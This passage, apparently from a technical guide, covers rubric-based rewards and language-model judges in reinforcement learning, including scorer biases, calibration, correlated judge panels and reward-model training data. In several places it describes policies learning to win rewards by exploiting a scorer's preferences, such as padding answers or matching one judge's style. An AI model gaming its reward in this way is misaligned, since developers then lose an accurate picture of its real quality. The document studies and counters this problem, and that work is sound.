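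With yes-or-no marks, a vague mention also has to score the same as either a complete omission or a full success. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses four marks for most of its criteria: 1 for met, 0.5 for partly met, 0 for omitted and −0.5 for wrong. In one of its examples, an answer met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.7 out of 100. With yes-or-no marks, it would have scored 14.3 or 57.1, depending on whether the scorer counted the partly met criteria as met.

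Another option is to stop minor merits from offsetting a serious fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels some criteria essential and gives a reward of zero to any answer that fails one. If avoiding aspirin were essential in the fever rubric, Answer A would score 0 and Answer B would keep its 0.60. If naming the emergency signs were essential too, both would score 0 and tie again. When every answer in a group fails an essential criterion, the policy has nothing to learn from. On three sets of questions about images, the paper's full method beat training with verifiable rewards by 0.8 to 1.7 points, but this rule is only one part of that method.

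A scorer's confidence can break some ties. When a language model marks a criterion, it assigns a probability to "true" and another to "false", and Jiang and colleagues use the difference between them as the mark. A criterion with a 0.95 probability of "true" then counts for 0.90, and one with 0.60 counts for 0.20. On one benchmark this ranked 98 of 140 tied pairs correctly, compared with 63 when the researchers used random numbers instead. On another it ranked 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 with random numbers, so the scorer's confidence was almost no help there. It would not help much with the two fever answers either, because a competent scorer would be sure of every mark.

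### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether rubrics make better rewards than overall grades. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each medical prompt, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, wrote one for each science prompt. Both models were given the reference answer in place of expert guidance, and they labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

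The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. They compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the scorer marks each criterion separately and a program calculates the weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In *implicit aggregation*, the scorer reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10, with no set formula for balancing the criteria.

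In *Rubrics as Rewards*, implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. It improved on direct grading, in which the scorer sees no rubric or reference, by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. GPT-4o-mini scored outputs during training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that this particular scorer rates highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way, because its questions have fixed answers.

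A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Grade by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
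| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Grading with only a reference answer and grading with only a rubric did almost equally well, and using both added about four points. A developer with good reference answers but no rubrics can therefore get much of the improvement over direct grading. Training the policy directly to imitate the expert answers scored 20.4%, lower than any of these methods.

The benefit of adding a rubric also depended on the scorer. In a comparison of four scorers on medical prompts, a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the rewards, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with the 14-billion-parameter version. With GPT-4o-mini, the policy's score rose from 25.3% to 27.9%.

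Changing the details of the rubric had a fairly small effect on scores. A policy trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%, as did one trained without the pitfall criteria, while one trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The researchers suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so their pitfall criteria may have been too general to help. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than rubrics specific to each prompt.

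Implicit aggregation leaves only one number per answer, so a developer can't see why an answer did badly or recalculate its score with new weights. Asking the scorer to mark each criterion before it gives an overall grade would preserve that information, but it would also make the scorer's responses longer.

### Who writes the rubric

In the HealthBench experiment, rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics written by a model that had seen a reference answer. The two training runs differed by one point, which is too little to rank them, but the result suggests that physicians' time may be better spent writing and checking references. Access to a reference mattered more than which model wrote the rubrics. Without references, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics, giving it the references raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%.

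Experts can also write one rubric for a whole task instead of one per prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, worked on a model that rewrites users' questions to improve document searches. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewritten question kept the user's meaning, and checked the resulting scores against the experts' grades before training. This was not a strict test, because it used the same rewritten questions that had supplied the explanations.

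The researchers combined the rubric with an automatic measure of search success. A policy trained on both found a passage with the answer among its top three results for up to 74.0% of questions. Training on the automatic measure alone gave 71.9%, no better than leaving the questions unchanged, even though its rewards were almost as varied. Finely graded rewards are therefore useful only if the differences between them reflect quality. The researchers designed the method for fields such as finance but tested it on general-knowledge questions with known answers.

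When a developer already has many pairs of outputs with one marked as preferred, a model can learn to write rubrics from them. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, gave a language model a preferred and a rejected answer and asked it for criteria that explained the preference. One prompt asked for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer was "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one was "I did not hear from you", so the model wrote a criterion about preserving the original meaning. The researchers kept a rubric only if the same language model, using that rubric, chose the preferred answer. They then trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics and another to apply them. On eight benchmarks, the two models together chose the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier judge of similar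 size.

Two later methods use reinforcement learning to train the rubric writer and the judge in turn. In Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues reward the rubric writer when its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer, and reward the judge for choosing that answer. This raised the average from 70.1% to 74.8%. They trained the judge first, and reversing the order lowered the average to 72.4%, probably because a weak judge gives the rubric writer unreliable rewards. Jiang and colleagues' Rubric-ARROW uses similar training for a judge that scores each answer alone. It averaged 73.1%, slightly less than Rubric-ARM, but it can score 16 answers without comparing them.

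All three methods depend on the original preferences being right. For the medical questions in *OpenRubrics*, existing reward models, not physicians, chose the preferred answers. A rubric that explains such a preference may just put the reward model's bias into words, and the filter will keep that rubric.

A rubric can also be a list of known mistakes. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rubric, built from 200 incorrect mathematics solutions generated by a 4-billion-parameter policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the correct answers, identified the error in each solution and wrote a short description of it, a keyword and instructions for recognising it. During training, the scorer picks the keywords that apply to a new solution, checks for the errors listed under them, and rejects the solution if it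 finds any.

Training with this list raised the policy's accuracy to 15.2%, compared with 10.5% when the same scorer had no list and 16.1% with a program that checked every answer. The paper's headline gain of 45% is the relative increase from 10.5% to 15.2%. The method needed less than a fifth as many correct answers as the checking program. The test had only 340 problems, so the method trailed the program by about three problems, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also reported each policy's best result during training, which tends to inflate all the figures.

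This approach suits hard-to-verify tasks, where a developer can check a few hundred outputs but not all of them. For non-verifiable tasks, experts would have to point out the mistakes. In either case, the list covers only mistakes someone has already seen, and a policy may learn to make others.

### What to store with each score

A score is much more useful later if the developer keeps a record of how it came about:

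| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Prompt and full output | Scoring the output again with a new rubric or scorer |
| Model and training checkpoint that produced the output | Finding the outputs that are close to the current policy's |
| Scorer's version, instructions and settings | Telling a better policy from a more generous scorer |
| Rubric version and scoring formula | Reproducing the score |
| Mark for each criterion | Changing the weights without paying for new judgments |
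| Written reasons | Checking the marks and training a generative reward model |

For pairwise scores, the record should also include both outputs and the order in which the scorer saw them. Yu and colleagues' scorer produces a structured record with its reasoning and an entry for each criterion. They store each criterion's type, weight and reference separately, and a program combines these with the scorer's marks to calculate the reward. The reasoning is worth the extra text, since Ye and Benton found that a reward model learned more from an expert's written assessments than from the scores.

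Older evaluation results often lack some of the information needed to train a reward model. If only each model's average score was kept, the reward model has nothing to train on. If the outputs were kept without the marks for each criterion, changing the criterion weights means scoring every output again. Two HealthBench scores may not be comparable if they came from different graders. *Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* used GPT-4.

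Even a simple correction for length requires information about the outputs beyond their scores. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, adjusts HealthBench scores by subtracting points for each character beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. KMed-31B's answers to the benchmark's hard questions averaged about 4,100 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score by roughly 16 points. It was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the adjustment, but afterwards it scored 25.3, compared with 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5.

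Rubrics change too. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, published its first results with rubrics labelled "draft-0". Physicians are reviewing the criteria, and the final rubrics will be version 1.0. The plan is to publish new scores then, along with the number of criteria the physicians kept, edited and deleted. The version numbers will let readers tell whether a score changed because of the agent or the rubric.

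## Measuring and correcting errors in the scores

A developer who compares a scorer's verdicts with trusted labels will find that some verdicts are wrong. The harm these errors do depends on their pattern as well as their number. If a tired physician scores some answers about fever too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel out over many answers, but they don't cancel out if the physician scores every long answer too high.

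### Random and systematic error

Suppose a scorer compares two answers, and each verdict has a probability *e* of flipping by accident. Let *p* be the probability that the first answer would win without such accidents. The label favours the first answer if it would have won and the verdict did not flip, or if it would have lost and the verdict did flip. The probability of this is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

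With *e* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.9, the result is 0.74. The first answer still wins most of the time, so a reward model trained on enough of these labels will rank it higher. But the gap between the two answers in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. The order stays the same as long as *e* is below 0.5, but the developer needs more labels to find it. For two closely matched answers, a flip rate of 0.2 requires about 2.8 times as many labels.

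A scorer's preference for long answers does not average out in this way. Length helps predict the scores, so the reward model learns to treat it as quality.

According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), earlier studies found that policies trained with a checking program tolerate random errors in it fairly well. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, however, a checker that systematically accepted wrong answers left some policies stuck at a poor level and made others collapse, and the damage depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

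Even a very consistent scorer can be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, but their rates of choosing the first answer were 19 and 13 percentage points away from the 50% expected of a judge that ignores order.

### Why accuracy misleads

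A scorer's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. It is 90% accurate on any mix of outputs, but the reliability of its "good" labels depends heavily on the mix. The table shows what happens with 1,000 outputs:

| Share of outputs that are good | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | "Good" labels that are right | Cohen's kappa |
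|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.80 |
| One fifth | 180 | 80 | 69% | 0.72 |
| One twentieth | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.43 |

When only 5% of outputs are good, about two in three "good" labels are wrong. A scorer that rejected every output would be 95% accurate but useless, because it would miss all the good ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Norman and colleagues found that judges that agreed with humans about 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a common test of chat answers, had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the 85% leaves out pairs that humans called ties, and 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70.

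Reporting the scorer's acceptance rates for good and bad outputs separately is more informative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) subtracts the second rate from the first, which gives 0.8 in the example. If the difference is zero or negative, more training will not help and may make the policy worse. If it is positive, errors mostly slow training, although accepting bad outputs often does more damage than rejecting good ones.

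A developer who knows how often the scorer accepts bad outputs and rejects good ones can correct for these errors on average. If both rates are 10% and the scorer accepts 26% of outputs, the true share of good outputs is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 20%. The developer can then train the reward model to give accepted outputs a 0.69 probability of being good, instead of 1. This target has to change as the policy improves, because the share of good outputs changes too.

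Such corrections work only if errors do not depend on features that the average error rates leave out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy checking programs, describes a correction for good outputs that the program rejects. The correction raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the program rejected correct answers because of their format, but it failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels depended on the model's own errors.

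Two scorers with the same error rates can also make very different mistakes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a judge's agreement with human preferences can hide its biases. A developer therefore has to test for known biases directly.

### The order of the answers

A developer can test whether a scorer favours one position by showing it each pair in both orders and counting how often the winner changes. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with four families of open models from 2024 and found that the winner changed for 55.4% of pairs.

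Random error alone cannot explain so many changes. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, the winner changes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, the winner changes with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The winner changed for 78.8% of the pairs that Google's Gemma judged, and the second formula gives the same rate if Gemma picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

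Newer models are usually much less affected by the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that swapping the answers changed 21% and 37% of the verdicts of two older OpenAI models, beyond the changes that came from asking the same question twice. For five language models from 2026, the figure was at most 6%. They also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost a small fraction as much to run. All eight showed the bias, which reached 24% in one of them, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. An instruction is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

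The layout of the prompt can determine which of two outputs a judge favours. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models compare summaries of news articles. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge was biased towards the summary placed next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, favoured the first summary when the article came before the pair and the second when the article came after.

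Asking the judge to compare two answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels the order bias. But if the winner changes with the order, the pair becomes a tie, and any real preference between the answers is lost. Zarei and colleagues also let the judges answer "equal" and had them reflect before choosing. Together these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effect separately, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align several judges with human preferences.

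A developer who can score each pair of answers in only one order should at least randomise that order, so that order bias acts much like random error in the labels. If the policy's newest answers always come first, the bias becomes systematic, and the reward model learns to favour whatever distinguishes the newest answers from older ones.

### Length and style

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a scorer that prefers them is not necessarily biased. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models rank one another's answers to 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight, but some of the longer answers may have been better.

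A better test is for the developer to pad one copy of an answer without adding information and cut something useful from another. A sound scorer should penalise the cut but not reward the padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports both comparisons for five models. All five usually preferred the complete answer to the shortened one. Three also favoured padded answers, while Claude slightly disfavoured them and GPT-4o showed almost no preference.

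Because the direction varies, the developer should pad the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others. All five of the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to favor the better answer less when it was padded. Padding only the worse answer would have made this bias look like good judgment. Some of this drop may be justified, since padding does make an answer worse.

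One correction is to give the scorer answers of equal length. In the news study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Zarei and colleagues then set a target length for each summary of a tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words and sent the summary back for rewriting until it was close enough to the target. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. This method suits summaries, but in medical advice a strict limit could remove a warning the parent needs.

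Another correction removes the influence of length from the scores, and may reveal that the scorer relied on little else. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. When the correct solution was verbose, an older model based on DeBERTa chose it 83.7% of the time before the correction and 46.6% after, which is no better than guessing. An 8-billion-parameter reward model had the opposite bias, favoring shorter solutions, and the same correction raised its accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%.

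Tone can matter even more than length. Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. A typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the tone also affected the 2026 language models. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. A developer can reduce the problem by having a model rewrite all the answers in one neutral style before scoring, then checking a sample for changes in content.

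### Preference for the scorer's own or related text

A language model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or it may write the best answers. To separate these explanations, Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. For each answer, they took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. A positive result means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did.

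All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias was 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its measured bias was only 0.97 places. The bias was about the same size whether or not the judges could see which model had written each answer. Removing the rubric did not reduce it either.

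Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that apparent self-preference can come from uncertainty. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, regardless of which model wrote it. When they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model, the judge often preferred that one too. This uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated, though some clear cases remained.

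The medical results are harder to explain this way. A judge that ranked answers at random would pull them all towards the middle of the list, so if its own answers were strong, it would tend to rank them lower than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5's answers had the best average rank, but it placed them almost one place higher than the other judges did. However, physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right about their own answers and the others wrong.

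The preference also extends to related models. Awuni and colleagues compared judges from four model families, none of which judged its own outputs. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the related judge than from the other three. Text from related models was more predictable to the judges, which assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability on average. When the researchers accounted for this predictability, the statistical effect of being related shrank by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore be part of the cause, but the study did not test this by changing the wording.

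The usual correction for a scorer's bias towards its own model family is to choose a scorer from a different family from the policy, or to use a panel in which no family dominates. If the bias is a fixed bonus for text from the scorer's family, it cancels out in GRPO when all the answers come from one policy, but it distorts the labels when the training data mixes outputs from several families. If the scorer favours the most predictable wording, it will still favour some of the policy's answers over others in GRPO.

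### Overconfidence and calibration

An overconfident scorer is right less often than its probabilities imply. Lukassen and colleagues found that Solar Decide, one of the typed decision models, gave its verdicts an average confidence of 90% but was right only 67% of the time on one set of questions. A developer can test for overconfidence by grouping the scorer's verdicts by confidence and comparing each group with trusted labels.

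The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the comparison. It is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of outputs in each:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in group *b*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a scorer gives 100 fever answers a 0.9 probability of being correct, and 70 of them are. It gives another 100 answers a 0.6 probability, and 60 of them are correct. The gaps between predicted and actual accuracy are 0.2 and zero, and each group holds half the outputs, so the ECE is 0.10.

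A scorer can have a low ECE without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. In this example 65% of the answers are correct, so a scorer that gave every answer 0.65 would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared error, also depends on how well the scorer separates the answers. It is 0.245 for the original scorer and 0.2275 for the constant scorer. Correcting the original scorer's 0.9 to 0.7 lowers its Brier score to 0.225, the best of the three, because its probabilities are now accurate and it still separates the two groups.

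The usual correction is a *Platt fit*, which adjusts every probability with the same two numbers:

*r* = σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b*)

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The developer chooses *a* and *b* so that the adjusted probabilities match the trusted labels as closely as possible. If *a* is below 1, extreme probabilities move towards the middle. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, for example, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.10 becomes 0.25. Changing *b* shifts all the probabilities up or down, which helps when a scorer is generally too generous or too strict.

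As long as *a* is positive, a Platt fit leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so a scorer that ranks padded answers too high will still do so afterwards. Lukassen and colleagues likewise found that better-calibrated decision models were no less biased. A scorer can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every group. If it gives every answer 0.7, but 60% of the long answers and 80% of an equal number of short ones are correct, the errors cancel out. A developer should check calibration separately for long and short answers, and for different topics.

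Some papers use "calibration" to mean agreement with another model. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict the marks GPT-5.4 would give their answers, and measured calibration by how well the predictions matched those marks.

### Calibrated Decision Rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a calibrated scorer could replace an answer key in mathematics. Their company, FuturixAI, built the scorer, a decision model of about 26 billion parameters based on Qwen3.8-27B. Given a problem and a solution, it outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They ran it on each solution with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, averaged the results and applied a Platt fit. They fitted this correction on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept it fixed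 during training.

They used these probabilities as rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Other runs used the same settings with different rewards. Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, so one run used random rewards to measure this effect. Another used the answer key. A third used the original Qwen3.8-27B, with the same prompt and calibration method, and took its probabilities for the two options. The test was MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

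| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Original Qwen3.8-27B, calibrated | 75.5% |
| Decision model, calibrated | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random-reward run shows that training alone explains little of the gain. The decision model's result was almost identical to the answer key's. The 95% interval for the difference was −1.75 to +1.50 points.

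On the policy's own answers, the decision model had an ECE of 0.074, about half the original Qwen model's 0.141. But the policies trained with them differed by only 1.3 points, which could be chance, so the experiment does not establish that better calibration produces a better policy. One reason for the small difference may be that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the policy could not have learned from those groups which answers were correct, even with a perfect scorer.

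The calibration also failed on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the original policy usually failed, giving it partial credit for correct steps. Only 17% of its answers during training were correct, but the decision model gave them an average probability of 28% of being correct. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key, though this difference could also be due to chance.

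A lower share of correct answers among the hard problems would produce this kind of overconfidence. In the data used for the Platt fit, 36% of the answers were correct. If only that share changed, an answer with a calibrated probability of 0.60 would have about a 0.35 chance of being correct among the hard problems. The lower share also made the scorer's acceptances less reliable. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepted 65% of correct answers and 9% to 10% of wrong ones, so only about 58% of the answers it accepted were correct. The researchers suggest repeating the fit with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

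The same Platt fit worked less well for code. Only 74% of programs with a raw readout above 0.9 from the decision model were correct. Refitting on 100 labelled programs lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

These results come from one run per reward with one small policy, and the scorer was about 15 times larger than the policy. Because the problems were mathematical, Agnihotri and Kapoor could also check all 25,600 training answers in each main run against an answer key and so measure calibration throughout training. A developer training a policy to give medical advice would have to detect the same overconfidence with far fewer trusted labels.

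### Averaging scores and using several scorers

Averaging reduces errors that vary from one judgment to the next, but not a bias that affects every mark. Suppose a scorer's marks for the same answer about fever vary randomly, with a standard deviation of one point. The average of 16 independent marks then has a standard deviation of a quarter of a point.

Using different scorers can cancel out some biases, for example if one favours long answers and another favours short ones. It can also correct occasional mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time, but language models often make the same mistakes.

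Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine language models from seven companies judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded which pairs each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two models' errors. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes the panel is worth is

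*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined judges from two different companies.

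The judges were older models and the tasks had fixed answers, so the numbers may differ for open-ended work with current models. But newer models share weaknesses too. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes, such as a different tone, tended to flip the verdicts of typed decision models and 2026 language models on the same prompts.

Disagreement in a panel can still help a developer decide which outputs to send to an expert. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 63.1% of the time when its members disagreed and 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous. Judges who made independent errors would almost never all be wrong together, but this panel was wrong on about one in eleven of the pairs it agreed on. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

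## Building the training set and fitting the reward model

Once developers know how far to trust the scores, they need to choose which scored outputs to train the reward model on. This choice matters as much as the fitting method, because a reward model can be accurate on its training outputs and still be inaccurate on the policy's outputs.

### Whose outputs to sample, and how many

The safest source of outputs is the policy itself. Aggarwal and colleagues trained three reward models, one on the policy's answers, one on answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and one on answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Only the one trained on the policy's answers gave better rewards than an untrained judge. The other two also became better at judging new answers from the model whose answers they were trained on, but this did not improve their rewards for the policy.

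Other models' outputs are still useful because a policy early in training may never write an excellent answer about a toddler's fever, yet the reward model will have to score one correctly when it appears. Answers from physicians or stronger models can supply the missing examples. However, the reward model may learn to identify the author instead of judging the answer, for instance by rewarding phrases that only the stronger model uses. Including good and bad answers from every source makes this shortcut less useful.

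Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem. A larger group is more likely to contain both good and bad answers. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, four answers have a 34% chance of including a correct one, and 16 answers have an 81% chance. But the scorer has to mark every answer, and answers to the same prompt have much in common. With 16,000 judgments, the scorer can mark 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts or four answers to each of 4,000. If the policy already produces a mixture of good and bad answers, scoring four per prompt covers more kinds of question.

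### Balancing high and low scores

Aggarwal and colleagues kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which stops a reward model from reaching high accuracy by giving every answer the same label. For graded scores, they recommend spreading the scores evenly across the scale.

Balancing the training set changes what a reward model's probabilities mean. Suppose 20% of the policy's answers are correct, but 50% of the training answers are. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of 0.2, and an output of 0.8 to a true probability of 0.5. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so a Platt fit on a sample with the policy's original share of correct answers can correct the probabilities afterwards.

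Graded scores tend to bunch in the middle of the scale, so a reward model trains on few examples of the extremes. Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict GPT-5.4's marks for five qualities. They sorted the marked answers into 25 cells, each combining one quality with one range of scores, such as a helpfulness mark of 8 or 9. They then drew one answer from each cell in turn, which gave rare scores more weight. When they drew answers at random instead, calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.020 to 0.024 on three benchmarks and by 0.009 on a fourth. The benefit is small, and they trained only once per condition, but the method needs no extra judgments.

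When bad outputs are scarce, a developer can create some. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* describes a shopping recommendation system whose developers paired outputs with the wrong users to get irrelevant examples for training their judge. The medical equivalent would be pairing an answer about fever with a question about back pain. Such mismatches are easy to recognise, so a reward model learns little from them about subtle mistakes such as a wrong dose.

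### Turning scores into pairs

Many reward models are trained on pairs of answers, which a developer can make from pointwise scores by comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose eight answers to the fever question score 9, 8, 8, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2. They form 28 pairs, of which two are ties, five differ by one point, and 21 differ by at least two points.

Dropping the seven close pairs removes the labels most likely to be wrong. Suppose each score contains random error with a standard deviation of one point, and all true differences are equally likely before scoring. Then the scores put two answers in the wrong order about 24% of the time when the gap is one point, 8% when it is two points, and 2% when it is three.

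The threshold also removes comparisons that would be useful later in policy training. In this example, the reward model isn't trained directly to distinguish the best answer from the two that scored 8, and an improving policy will produce more and more answers of that quality. Some prompts disappear altogether, because eight answers that all scored 6 or 7 give no pairs with a two-point gap. A developer with the budget for a few more judgments could have the scorer compare the answers in close pairs directly instead of dropping all those pairs.

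The 21 pairs come from only eight scores, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would. If the answer that scored 2 deserved an 8, six of the pairs are unreliable. Prompts with widely spread scores also supply far more pairs than others. Dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs from its prompt keeps a few prompts from dominating training.

Finer scores can reduce the number of ties. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark answers from 1 to 5, then averaged the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gave 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score was 4.4. This eliminated ties, which had made up 14.7% of pairs, but the share of pairs ranked in the same order as in an existing dataset rose only from 75.4% to 76.7%. A decimal that breaks a tie is therefore weak evidence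 that one answer is better. When the model reasoned before marking, it put all its probability on a single mark every time for 88% of the prompts, so those scores were whole numbers again.

### Splitting the data by prompt

Before fitting the reward model, the developer sets some data aside for testing. All the answers to one prompt should go on the same side of the split. If the developer divided the 21 fever pairs at random, the same answers would appear in both training and test pairs, and the reward model could do well on the test by memorizing them. A question about a four-day fever is similar enough to the original that it should go on the same side too.

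Choosing between versions of the reward model requires a third set of examples, separate from the training and test sets. If a developer picks the best of 20 versions by test score, its score will partly reflect luck. Aggarwal and colleagues used 100 held-out examples to choose a version, which is enough to reject a failed run but not to tell two similar versions apart.

### Fitting a scalar reward model

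To build a scalar reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For pairs, the standard choice is the *Bradley–Terry* loss. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(first answer wins) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

loss = −ln σ(*r*preferred − *r*rejected)

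If the preferred answer gets a reward of 2 and the other gets 1, the preferred answer's predicted chance of winning is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the preferred answer's reward relative to the other's, and it does so most strongly on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

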